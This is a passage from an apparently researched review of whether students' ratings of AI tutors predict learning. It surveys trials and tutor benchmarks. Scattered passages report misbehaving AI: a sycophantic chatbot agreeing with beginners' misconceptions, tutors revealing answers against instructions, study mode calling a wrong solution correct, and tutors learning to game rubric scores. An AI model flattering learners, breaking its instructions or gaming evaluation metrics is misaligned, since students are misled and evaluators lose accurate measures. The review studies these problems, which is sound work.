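| 1 | Misleading or wrong feedback |

Niousha and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as helpful, then looked for features of the feedback, and of the student's next version, that predicted a helpful rating. With everything else they measured held constant, correct and relevant guidance raised the odds of a helpful rating by about 42%, while identifying the student's mistake lowered them by about 41%. They conclude that students like feedback that guides them to the next step and are less pleased with feedback that only identifies a mistake.

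The result for guidance is firmer than the result for identifying mistakes, because only the guidance result was also significant when the researchers left out the measures of what students did next. About 97% of the feedback identified a mistake, so the estimate for identifying mistakes depends on a small number of exceptions. The researchers also tested seven criteria at once, which makes it more likely that one would look important by chance. They didn't directly compare feedback that only identified a mistake with feedback that also gave guidance, though their conclusion requires that comparison.

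The tutors were not supposed to reveal the answer, but the first did so in about 6% of its feedback and the second in about 0.35%. Students applied the feedback correctly more often when it revealed the answer. For the first tutor, the average success rate was 67.8% with the answer and 50.9% without it. For the second, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%, although it revealed only about 25 answers. The researchers suspect that students were copying, which seems likely. The student who copies x = 6 would also count as having applied the feedback correctly. Revealing the answer had no significant effect on helpfulness ratings, but it happened too rarely to rule out an effect.

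Niousha and colleagues also claim that students' ratings were more strongly associated with what they did with the feedback than with the quality of the teaching. The wording of the scale makes this hard to test. A student who chooses 5 is both rating the feedback and reporting that the program now works, and there is no option for a student who fixed the program but found the feedback useless. The wording therefore creates some of the link between correct changes and high ratings. Treating 4s and 5s alike reduces the problem, but 5 is still the only option that mentions a working program.

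The strength of the predictions doesn't support the claim either. The researchers scored each model on a scale where 0 means it predicts no better than giving every rating the same probability of being helpful. The model based on the teaching criteria scored 0.0048, the model based on students' changes scored 0.0047, and a model combining both sets of measures scored 0.0064. In favour of the claim, the model based on students' changes needed only two measures to do about as well as the other did with seven, and both were clearly significant. But each model explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and part of that came from knowing which tutor had written the feedback.

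An instructor who saw only the ratings would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the feedback met the criteria or whether students used it well. GPT-4.1 agreed only moderately with two human judges on the teaching criteria (kappas of 0.65 and 0.44), so its errors may have weakened the measured relationships. The study also had no later test, so it can't show which feedback taught students the most.

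### Playing better with help but not without it

Li and colleagues tested how well people could play the board game Othello after having access to AI help. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and capturing each other's, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. In the study, 111 adults played three puzzles taken from the end of a game. During the first, they could talk to an assistant based on GPT-5.5, which had access to the best move and would reveal it if asked. They played the other two alone. Another 100 adults played all three without AI.

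In the first puzzle, people with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without it. They also rated their own performance higher, at 3.14 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.01. When they played alone, their lead shrank to 0.25 discs per game, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09). They still rated their performance higher than the other group did, at 2.95 compared with 2.51.

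Among those who had used the assistant, people who did better with it tended to do worse without it. The correlation was −0.31. How they used the assistant may explain why:

| What people often did in the first puzzle | Correlation with score in the first puzzle | Correlation with score when playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the next move | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| Explained their own thinking | −0.05 | 0.36 |

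A player who keeps asking for the next move can score well without learning how to choose one. Learning researchers call this kind of asking executive help-seeking. They contrast it with instrumental help-seeking, in which learners ask for just enough help to continue by themselves.

On average, people who had used the assistant played Othello as well alone as people who had never used it, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that the assistant made them worse. The study also doesn't prove that explaining your thinking improves your play. People who do this may pay more attention to the board anyway, and the researchers had only weak measures of their skill before they used the assistant. An experiment could settle this by asking a randomly chosen half of the players to explain each move. Testing the players some days later would also help, because in this study the unaided puzzles came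 soon after the first one.

Two players, whom the researchers chose as extreme cases, show how misleading a rating could be. One opened by asking "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This player narrowly won the first puzzle with 33 discs, rated their own success 6 out of 7, and strongly agreed that the assistant had matched their intentions. Playing alone, they averaged 24 discs. The other player asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, and never asked for a move. They lost the first puzzle badly, with 19 discs, and called the assistant "not helpful". They then averaged 36 discs alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

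### When a chatbot agrees with a beginner's mistake

Explaining your thinking also gives an assistant a chance to correct it. One Othello player wanted to place a disc next to an empty corner and insisted that the opponent couldn't then take the corner. The assistant showed that the opponent could capture the disc diagonally, and the player said they hadn't realised diagonals counted. If the player had only asked for the best move, the misunderstanding might never have come up.

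A student may learn little from a sycophantic chatbot because it may not disagree when the student is wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had 24 beginners find faults in machine-learning models with the help of two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. With the sycophantic chatbot, they were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent more time relying on unhelpful answers. Most of them didn't notice that it was being too agreeable. The study was small, but the danger is greatest for beginners, who don't know enough to recognise when the chatbot should have contradicted them. If a student solving an equation says that 3(x − 2) is 3x − 2 and the chatbot agrees, the student will make the mistake in both the homework and the test, but may still have enjoyed the conversation.

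### What students can judge

Students know a lot about what it was like to use a chatbot. *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction* (Benton and Ryalls, 2016) defends ratings of teachers because students have repeatedly seen first-hand what happened in the classroom. In the same way, a student can report that a hint was confusing, the tone was condescending, the chatbot lost the equation or the page froze, and a developer can confirm these faults without giving an exam.

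Complaints can be useful even when students are wrong about how much they learned. In the Harvard interviews, 14 of the 17 students disliked being interrupted so often when the active classes switched from group work to the instructor's feedback, and ten worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. An instructor could address both problems without going back to lecturing. The Othello player who called the assistant "not helpful" said they wanted the best move and the general strategy, but that it tended to just tell them to think about the opponent's options. A developer could have the assistant explain strategy without revealing every move.

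The Berkeley course could make such reports easier to use by asking only whether the feedback was clear, since its software already checks whether the program works. The timing of questions about learning also matters. The Othello player who kept typing "now?" lowered their rating of their own success from 6 to 1 after playing alone. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend testing students early in a course to show them how much they are really learning. A chatbot could do this on a small scale by asking the student to solve 4(x − 3) = 20 without help before asking how useful the explanation was.

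## Do AI tutors that students like improve their results?

To answer this question, researchers need to know how students rated the tutor and how those same students did on a later test without it. For the student with the equation, they could ask today how helpful the chatbot's explanation was, then ask the student to solve 4(x − 3) = 20 without the chatbot next week. Researchers should also assign tutors at random. Otherwise, keen students might like the tutor more and get better marks even if it taught them nothing.

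Very few studies measure both how students rate an AI tutor and how well they perform. Most trials of AI tutors record only results, and most studies of ratings don't include a test. Niousha and colleagues, who collected 3,869 ratings from programming students, do not claim that perceived helpfulness reflects learning. Among the studies that measure both, some ask students how much they learned instead of how helpful the tutor was, and others survey only a few dozen students.

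### Practice and exams in Turkish schools

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two GPT-4 chatbots with nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. GPT Base worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time, while GPT Tutor gave teacher-designed hints instead of the answer. A third group practised without AI. According to The Hechinger Report, students had four 90-minute practice sessions on different topics and took a test without AI after each one.

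| | Practice score compared with no AI | Test score compared with no AI | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much as the others |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | They had done better in the test |

The percentages are relative to the group without AI. If that group averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both practice and the test, students with GPT Base would average about 44 in practice and 25 in the test. Students with GPT Tutor would average about 68 in practice and 30 in the test.

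The researchers think GPT Base did harm because students asked it for answers instead of working them out. The hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. But GPT Tutor also made fewer mistakes than GPT Base, because teachers had given it the correct solutions. The trial can't separate the effect of its greater accuracy from the effect of withholding answers.

Students in both groups overestimated their own results. GPT Tutor's users were more optimistic than the other chatbot's users and also did better on the test, so a school could have identified the better of the two chatbots by asking students. But if it had relied on their answers to compare GPT Tutor with ordinary practice, it would have expected a gain that the test didn't show. Like METR's software developers, the students couldn't see how they would have done without AI.

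These were beliefs about learning and test performance, not ratings of helpfulness. Students who thought GPT Tutor had raised their marks would probably have called it helpful, but a later study in Boston found that answers to the two questions can differ.

### A chatbot that students liked and learned from

A popular chatbot can also improve results, even without special safeguards. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students had ChatGPT open on their screens, and 68% of them used some form of AI. Among those who used it, 88% called it helpful for the task.

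Immediately afterwards, everyone took a test without AI. The group that had been given access scored an average of 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. This is a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, the group was still 5.1 points ahead. These averages include students who had access but never used the AI. If access made no difference to those students, the ones who did use it gained about 10 points on the first test.

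Students with access to the AI also estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while students without access expected too large an effect. The subgroups that gained most also thought they had gained most. This is the best evidence so far that students can sometimes judge what an AI tool has taught them. But these are group averages, and an individual student's estimate could still be far off. Almost every user called the AI helpful, so that rating is of little use for identifying who learned more.

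The gain itself is somewhat uncertain because the first test had only five questions and students with access broke the rules more often while taking it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most a modest part of the difference.

The difference in tasks may explain why ordinary ChatGPT helped these students while GPT Base harmed the Turkish ones. In Turkey, the chatbot could solve maths problems, which was the skill tested. At Middlebury, it could write the essay, but the test covered knowledge of the topic. Students with access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so the AI mostly replaced work that the test didn't measure.

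How students used the AI mattered too. About half of the users mainly asked it to explain things, and their test scores stayed higher through the week. About a third mainly had it do the work for them. Their first essays were better, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote another without AI. Students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning.

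Liking and learning also rose together in a study of 194 Harvard physics students (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Students learned more and were more engaged with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class with a human instructor, which is an unusually demanding comparison. However, two experienced teachers wrote the tutor's instructions for each lesson, and KQED points out that students used it in scheduled sessions supervised over Zoom. Students who are free to stop whenever they want might get less out of it.

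### A well-liked tutor at Boston University

Gold and Geng (2024), in *On the Helpfulness of a Zero-Shot Socratic Tutor*, studied a GPT-4 tutor in a data science course with 127 students. The tutor had the homework and its solutions but was told to reply with a guiding question. In a survey halfway through the course, 34 users gave it an average of 4.0 out of 5 for helping them learn the material. Ordinary ChatGPT got 3.6, the lectures 3.5 and the human teaching assistants 4.2. So students don't always dislike a tutor that answers with questions.

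This tutor wasn't always strict, though. An independent reviewer read 347 exchanges about homework problems and found that the tutor gave away the main idea in 19% of them and the complete answer in 12%. Gold and Geng don't think this explains its popularity, because the average exchange revealed only minor details. But students may remember getting a complete answer better than they remember an average exchange.

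In a second survey, near the end of the course, 91% of 45 users called the tutor very or moderately helpful. When it came to their midterm exam marks, 24% thought the tutor had improved them, 65% thought it had made no difference, and 11% thought it had lowered them. So most of the students who found the tutor helpful didn't think it had raised their marks. They may have meant that it helped with the homework.

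The second survey wasn't anonymous, so Gold and Geng could link the answers to marks in two exams that students took on paper, without AI. Light users of the tutor averaged 75%, moderate users 73% and heavy users 67%. Struggling students are likely to ask for more help, so the researchers adjusted for programming experience. They still estimated that heavy use lowered marks by 13 points and light use by 6.

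Those estimates probably reflect who seeks help more than what the tutor did. The same calculation suggests that using the textbook lowered marks by 8 points and that using ChatGPT raised them by 4. Gold and Geng also doubt these results, and suspect that students who ask for help are less inclined to persist with a problem alone, whatever their experience.

The analysis also relates marks to how much students used the tutor, not to how helpful they found it. The first survey's ratings were anonymous, so nobody could link them to marks. Students liked the tutor overall, and it had no visible benefit in the exams, but the study can't show whether those who liked it most learned more or less than the rest.

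### When the more helpful tool does more of the work

*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* by Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues describes a small experiment from October 2026. Eighteen computer science students wrote unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works as it should. Ten used a general AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which could write the tests for them. The other eight used TestCompass, which points out behaviour the student hasn't tested yet but doesn't write code.

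| | General AI | TestCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Willingness to recommend the tool (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Requirements tested, first task | 90.8% | 85.4% |
| Requirements tested, second task | 96.2% | 89.4% |
| Planted faults detected, first task | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Planted faults detected, second task | 91.5% | 80.8% |
| Time spent working on tests, first task | 11.1 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
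| Time spent working on tests, second task | 8.9 minutes | 27.1 minutes |

The difference in helpfulness was statistically significant, but none of the differences in requirements tested or faults detected were. Fang and colleagues suggest that perceived helpfulness may not fully reflect how effective an AI tool is. Their results fit this idea but are weak evidence for it, because the general AI did better on average on all four requirement and fault measures, and with only 18 students even a large real difference could fail to reach significance. The groups were also not fully random, because one student assigned to TestCompass used a general assistant instead and the researchers counted that student in the general AI group.

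These figures measure students' performance with their tools. The students never wrote tests without them, so the experiment can't show which group learned more. TestCompass users spent more time doing the work themselves, which may have taught them something, but neither group thought its knowledge of testing had improved.

The tools' recommendation scores were much closer than their helpfulness ratings. Three of the ten general AI users rated the tool highly for helpfulness but gave it a 1 or a 2 when asked whether they would recommend it to future students. They may have thought it could help them finish but still be a poor choice for someone learning the subject. This is only a guess based on three students, but a school could easily ask both questions.

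Fang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Bassner and colleagues compared a purpose-built programming tutor, ChatGPT and no AI. Students' preferences differed, but their learning gains did not differ significantly.

Easily noticed mistakes can lower ratings more than serious ones. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people worked on maths problems with an AI tutor, with AI "peers" designed to make mistakes, with both, or with neither. On a test without AI, those who had used only the tutor got about 59% of answers right, compared with 42% for those who had used neither. Participants also rated the peers for helpfulness, competence, warmth and trustworthiness. They gave lower ratings on nearly every quality to the peer that made only arithmetic errors than to the one that made only conceptual errors. The researchers suggest that arithmetic errors are easier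 to notice. A tutor that taught a false rule with perfect arithmetic could therefore be rated higher than one that taught the correct rule but made arithmetic errors.

### The Maryland trial

Most of the larger trials measured results without asking students to rate the tutor. The one with the most worrying result took place at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The university had already piloted its AI assistant in a few classes, and the pilot's manager said in the university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* that "the anecdotal reports have been pretty good". The university then decided to measure the effects.

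In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would get an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used course materials selected by the instructor. The classes had 2,379 students. Where instructors taught the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in classes with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this result was only weakly significant (P < 0.10). Homework scores were no better with the assistant and may have been worse.

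Students with access also participated 0.90 standard deviations less in online activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, compared with 11% for practice or test preparation and less than 1% for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have replaced some of the activities through which students normally learn.

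The researchers support this explanation with survey results about contact with instructors, not satisfaction. Students who used the assistant were more likely than others in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions and sent them fewer messages. The good reports from the pilot came from different classes. There are no published ratings from the students whose grades fell, so the trial is not evidence that students liked a tutor that lowered their grades.

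In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education researcher Brendan Bartanen (2026) also doubts that the assistant lowered grades. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If the same share used it in the matched courses, and the whole effect came through them, their grades must have fallen by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Yet about 40% of the students who used the assistant had only one session.

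The effect could have reached other students indirectly, for example if instructors taught differently because they expected students to use the assistant. Liu and colleagues say the results have to be read in light of how widely people use AI at the university and elsewhere. Chance is also a serious possibility, because each group had only 15 instructors, and instructors differ in how strictly they mark. A few strict markers in the group with the assistant could lower its grades without any difference in learning.

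Final grades are also a poor substitute for an unaided test. They usually combine exams with coursework. If some courses gave marks for the online activities, lower participation would have reduced grades directly.

Bartanen also objects that the assistant was hardly a tutor. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors ended the term with it in the mode that guides students towards the answer. The trial suggests that giving students access to a chatbot may not help them, but it provides little evidence about a tutor that guides students and that they use regularly.

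### Students who don't use the tutor

Low use is a common problem, so schools have a good reason to care whether students like a tutor. In a trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools, nearly every student with access tried it. But students consulted it after only 17% of their mistakes, LA School Report says, and learned about as much as they would have without it.

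Two of the same researchers then helped test a tutor that gives help without being asked. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, studied more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same county. Right after a student made a mistake, the tutor went through the solution with them one step at a time. According to FutureEd, the researchers think this helped because students couldn't skim a finished example. If they are right, students don't need to like a tutor before it can improve their learning.

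A tutor's appeal may still affect how much students use it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Jing Liu, of a maths website called Goblins that 6,000 students in Arizona could use. Students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher, and Liu thinks this made them want to use the website. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the end-of-year test than similar students who used it less. But students weren't randomly assigned to use it more, so those who did may have been more motivated to begin with. Teachers also chose which students to give problems to, and some skipped the website altogether, so use didn't depend only on its appeal.

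Restricting a tutor isn't always better for learning either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam and paid them for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did significantly better than those who had to read on their own first. This seems to contradict the Turkish study, but these students could earn money by understanding a textbook, so they had less reason to ask for the answers than teenagers with a page of equations to finish.

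AI tutors sometimes make no difference. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a semester-long trial with about 450 undergraduates in which an AI tutor affected neither their marks nor their interest, confidence or engagement.

### A tutor with a teacher checking every message

The result from British schools was more encouraging than the one from Maryland, but the AI worked under very different conditions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 on Eedi's maths website. Pupils who got the first question on a topic wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. Researchers randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM and could change it before the pupil saw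 it.

| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered at least one follow-up question correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The question on the next topic is the best test of learning, because pupils answered it without help. Pupils tutored by supervised LearnLM scored 5.5 percentage points higher on it than those with human tutors, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. That is promising, but the two could still be equally good, or the human tutors slightly better. The test was also a single multiple-choice question on a closely related topic, and both organisations had an interest in the result.

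In this trial, the group with better results also gave slightly higher ratings. Pupils who got tutoring rated its helpfulness 3.9 out of 5 on average, while pupils who got hints rated them 3.6. Only 27 pupils answered the survey, and the researchers put the probability of a real difference at about 75%. The 3.9 average covers chats with both LearnLM and human tutors, so it doesn't show whether pupils liked LearnLM more or less than a person.

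The human tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged. When they stepped in, they most often did so to change the pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after pupils had lost patience, and one tutor said that some lost interest in the problem. The tutors therefore spared pupils some of the effort that can make good teaching unpopular. Without the tutors, pupils might have rated LearnLM lower, or given up and learned less.

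The trial had no group that used LearnLM without supervision, so nobody knows how much the supervision contributed. Stanford SCALE's review of the wider research, *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, concludes that human oversight makes students engage more but doesn't raise achievement. The Maryland assistant also lacked other features of the LearnLM setup. Eedi's website started the chat as soon as a pupil made a mistake, and LearnLM had the question, the wrong answer and the likely misconception behind it. Any of these features, or the weaknesses of the Maryland trial, could explain part of the difference.

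AI can also support human teaching by advising the tutor. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 783 online tutors and about 1,000 American school students. Students passed the short test at the end of a maths session 66% of the time when their tutor had access to the AI's suggestions, compared with 62% when the tutor did not. For students of tutors with lower ratings from their company, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%.

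Without the AI, students rated their sessions 4.77 out of 5 on average, and access to the AI changed this by less than 0.01. This doesn't establish that students failed to notice better teaching. The pass rate rose by the equivalent of about 0.08 standard deviations. A rise of the same relative size in the session ratings would be about 0.06 points at most, which is within the trial's margin of error of 0.07. The ratings were also so close to 5 that they had little room to rise.

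### How well do ratings predict learning?

The evidence shows that students can like an AI tutor that doesn't teach well, but it doesn't show that ratings and learning are unrelated. In the Middlebury and Harvard studies, students responded well to AI and learned more with it. In Turkey, students misjudged the benefit of AI but were right about which chatbot was better. Students' opinions are probably poor predictors of learning, and least reliable for deciding whether a tutor is better than no tutor.

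Researchers cannot yet estimate how poorly students' ratings of AI tutors predict their results. A trial of two tutors gives only one comparison between ratings and results, and even if the two were unrelated, the higher-rated tutor would produce better results half the time by chance. Researchers on university teaching needed dozens of classes to estimate how closely ratings of teachers follow exam marks, and no comparable set of trials exists for AI tutors.

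It is also too early to say how much the type of tutor, the supervision and the test each contribute to the mixed results, because the trials differ in all three. The Turkish study is the best evidence that the tutor's design matters, because its two chatbots used the same model and its students took the same tests. There is no equally direct evidence about supervision. A question minutes later, an exam a week later and a final grade measure different things, so a tutor could do well on one and badly on another.

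Ratings are probably most misleading when a chatbot can do exactly what the test will require. A student who has the chatbot solve an equation skips the work the test will assess, while one who asks it to explain carbon capture still has to read and understand the reply. Researchers could check this by giving the same students both kinds of task with the same chatbot and comparing their ratings with their test scores on each.

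A university could start with data it already has. At Berkeley, 639 students rated the programming tutor's feedback in autumn 2025. If the course compared each student's average rating with their mark on a later exam taken without AI, it could estimate the correlation to within about 0.08. It would need to adjust for how well students could program beforehand, and the result would apply only to students using that one tutor. To find out whether a better-liked tutor also teaches better, the course would have to randomly assign students to two tutors. It would need about 400 students per tutor to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in exam marks.

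## How else can an AI tutor's quality be measured?

A fair comparison of two tutors needs hundreds of students and a test they take without help, so most developers use quicker measures. They score a tutor's replies against a list of good teaching habits, ask experts to compare whole lessons, or look at what students do after a reply. None of these measures depends on whether the student liked the answer, but a tutor can do well on any of them without teaching much.

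### Eight criteria for a tutor's reply

A pedagogical rubric defines teaching behaviours, such as locating a mistake, and someone scores a reply against them. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) combined several earlier lists into eight criteria for replies to a student who has made a mistake in maths. For each criterion, a rater chooses one of three labels, such as "yes", "to some extent" and "no", one of which is the desired label.

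The table applies the criteria to the guiding question about 3(x − 2) = 12, in which the chatbot only asks what the 3 does to each term inside the bracket:

| Criterion | Desired label | Label for the guiding question |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that there is a mistake | Yes | To some extent (it only implies one) |
| Points to where the mistake is | Yes | Yes |
| Reveals the final answer | No | No |
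| Gives correct and relevant guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Makes clear what to do next | Yes | Yes |
| Fits what the student said before | Yes | Yes |
| Tone | Encouraging | Neutral |
| Sounds natural | Yes | Yes |

The guiding question gets six desired labels out of eight. The worked solution would get five. It states the mistake outright, but it misses three labels because it reveals the answer, leaves the student nothing to do and is also neutral in tone. The student preferred the worked solution, rating it 5 and the guiding question 3.

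Maurya and colleagues report the share of a tutor's replies that get the desired label on each criterion. If a tutor avoids revealing the answer in 150 replies out of 200, it scores 75% on that criterion. The researchers don't add the scores together because nobody has established how much each criterion should count.

They used this method to build MRBench, a collection of 192 conversations with replies from seven AI models and from human tutors. These are some of the scores:

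| | Expert teachers | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 76% | 94% | 94% |
| Locates the mistake | 63% | 84% | 84% |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 91% | 53% | 81% |
| Makes clear what to do next | 76% | 46% | 74% |
| Encouraging tone | 92% | 38% | 16% |

The models are old, but the table shows why separate criteria are useful. GPT-4 was excellent at recognising mistakes but gave away the answer almost half the time, and a single helpfulness score would have hidden that difference.

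The teachers' low scores for recognising mistakes show a weakness of rating single replies. An experienced teacher may ask "How did you get that?" before telling a student about a mistake. A rater who sees only this reply has to mark it down, although it may be the start of a good explanation.

Two people separately labelled 40 of the conversations, and their agreement was fairly high, with an average kappa of 0.71. But the four raters were computer science postgraduates, and Maurya and colleagues didn't require teaching experience. Experienced teachers might have agreed just as closely on different labels.

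A criterion's definition also affects the scores. When Niousha and colleagues used these criteria to evaluate the Berkeley programming tutors, they accepted a neutral tone as well as an encouraging one. Both tutors scored 100% for tone, so the criterion couldn't distinguish between them.

AI judges can apply the rubric to far more replies than people can, but less accurately. *AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on four of the criteria. GPT-5 chose the same label as the human raters 66% of the time, and a small model trained on labels like theirs did so 72% of the time. Prometheus 2 matched the raters 47% of the time, although it was built specifically for evaluation.

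### TutorBench and MathTutorBench

MRBench applies the same criteria to every reply. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate list of criteria, written by subject experts, for each of its 1,490 examples. The examples cover six high-school science and maths subjects, and in each one a model has to explain something a student didn't follow, give feedback on a student's work, or offer a hint. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then marks whether the reply meets each criterion.

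A reply earns 5 points for each important criterion it meets and 1 for each of the others, and loses 5 for each serious fault. Its score is the total divided by the most points it could earn. Suppose hints about 3(x − 2) = 12 earn 5 points for pointing to the bracket, 5 for leaving the student a step to work out and 1 for praising what was right, and lose 5 for revealing that x = 6. The guiding question would meet the first two criteria and score 10 out of 11, or 91%. The worked solution would gain 5 points for pointing to the bracket and lose 5 for revealing the answer, so it would score zero.

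If the task were to explain the error instead, the criteria might require the tutor to state the rule, and the guiding question would score badly. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed to teach through back-and-forth conversation, had this problem. It scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for ordinary GPT-5. TutorBench marks only one reply, and Srinivasa and colleagues attribute part of the gap to replies that stopped partway to ask the student a question. But study mode also missed more criteria when its answers were complete, and in one case it told a student that a wrong solution was correct.

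Meta's Muse Spark leads the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *TutorBench* with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 55.7%. The leaderboard doesn't include the newest generation of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 53.0%, lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so either its teaching hasn't improved or the criteria don't measure the improvement.

Srinivasa and colleagues kept an example only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. Because the benchmark consists of cases that models found hard, a score of 55% doesn't mean that a tutor fails nearly half the time with ordinary students.

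*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests a tutor's knowledge separately from its teaching. Its seven tasks include solving a problem, finding the first wrong step in a student's work and writing the tutor's next reply. A small reward model scores the replies. Macina and colleagues trained it on pairs of replies in which one taught better by their criteria, for example by asking a question instead of giving part of the solution.

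The reward model was tested on novice tutors' replies paired with expert teachers' rewrites of them. It scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. Leading reward models trained on general human preferences did only slightly better than chance. A developer who trains a tutor with one of these general models can't expect it to reward what expert teachers do.

However, the check is partly circular, because the experts' rewrites tended to replace answers with hints and questions, which the reward model was trained to score highly. The model can detect a style of teaching, but this doesn't establish that the style suits every student.

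The style is also easy to produce on request. When simply told to respond as an experienced and caring teacher, GPT-4o beat the human teachers' replies 50% of the time. This rose to 82% when the instructions listed behaviours such as asking guiding questions, although the model's knowledge of maths was the same. Qwen2.5-Math solved 88% of the problems but won only 6% of the time. The project's public leaderboard, *A Benchmark for Measuring Open-ended Pedagogical Capabilities of LLM Tutors*, lists the same eight older models as the paper, so it doesn't show how current tutors perform.

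### Knowing when to help

A good tutor should sometimes give more help. If a student has already tried the guiding question twice and is close to giving up, a worked example may be the best reply, but it would score lower under a rubric that always penalises giving answers. *tutormoments preview* makes this criticism of MRBench and MathTutorBench.

*TutorMoments* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, tries to judge tutors by what each situation requires. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and marked more than 1,500 moments when the tutor had to choose between making the work easier and asking for harder thinking. Where teachers disagreed about what a moment called for, the majority decided. A language model then takes over as the tutor for five turns, with another model playing the student, and an automatic scorer checks whether the tutor did what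 the moment required.

When the models were told little more than to tutor well, they tended to help too much. Instructions that explained the choice between helping and holding back improved every model's scores. The human tutors in the transcripts got low marks, pushing for harder thinking in only 18% of the moments that called for it. Ai2 warns against concluding that AI tutors are better than people, because the teachers had looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better.

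### Rubrics have some of the same faults as ratings

Rubric scores are still people's judgements, or an AI's imitation of them, although a rubric can look more objective than a helpfulness rating because it has definitions and often comes from education researchers. In *ExplainRoute*, Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a programming tutor that asks students to explain a line of code instead of explaining it for them. Three teaching assistants used a rubric to score 200 replies from five versions of the tutor on five qualities, each from 1 to 5.

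The average kappa between two assistants was only 0.32 for the overall score, mainly because of a ceiling effect. Average scores were 4.8 or 4.9 on three of the qualities, including whether the reply avoided giving away the answer. Agreement was much higher on whether the student could act on the reply (0.71) and whether the tutor had understood the student's thinking (0.57).

Using the rubric, the assistants did detect a bad tutor. They scored a version that couldn't see the student's explanation 0.74 points lower than the version that chose its strategy to fit the student. But they scored the adaptive version almost the same as two simpler versions that always used one strategy. Raters can use a rubric like this to screen out a tutor that ignores what the student said, but not to choose between three reasonable ones.

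An AI judge's overall scores correlated at 0.57 with the assistants'. The judge scored the version that couldn't see the explanation much lower than the assistants did (2.8 versus 3.9). The assistants and the AI judge saw which version had written each reply, so their expectations may have affected their scores. Gai and colleagues make no claim about learning, because no students used the tutor.

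Rubrics share other problems with helpfulness ratings. In TutorBench, experts judging the same criterion agreed 75% of the time on average. If they passed about half of the criteria, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.5. *StudentBench* counted whether each of six teaching behaviours appeared at least once in a conversation, which the researchers acknowledge favours wordier tutors. Training a tutor to raise its rubric score can also make the score less informative. For example, a tutor that has learned to end every reply with a question will pass many criteria, even when the student needed an explanation.

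### Comparing whole lessons

Experts who read a whole conversation can give credit for a question that helps the student a few turns later. Google evaluated LearnLM this way. Each written scenario describes a student and what they want to learn. People with teaching expertise play the student in conversations with different tutors, and experts compare the conversations on a scale from −3 to +3, where the sign shows which tutor they prefer and the size shows how strongly.

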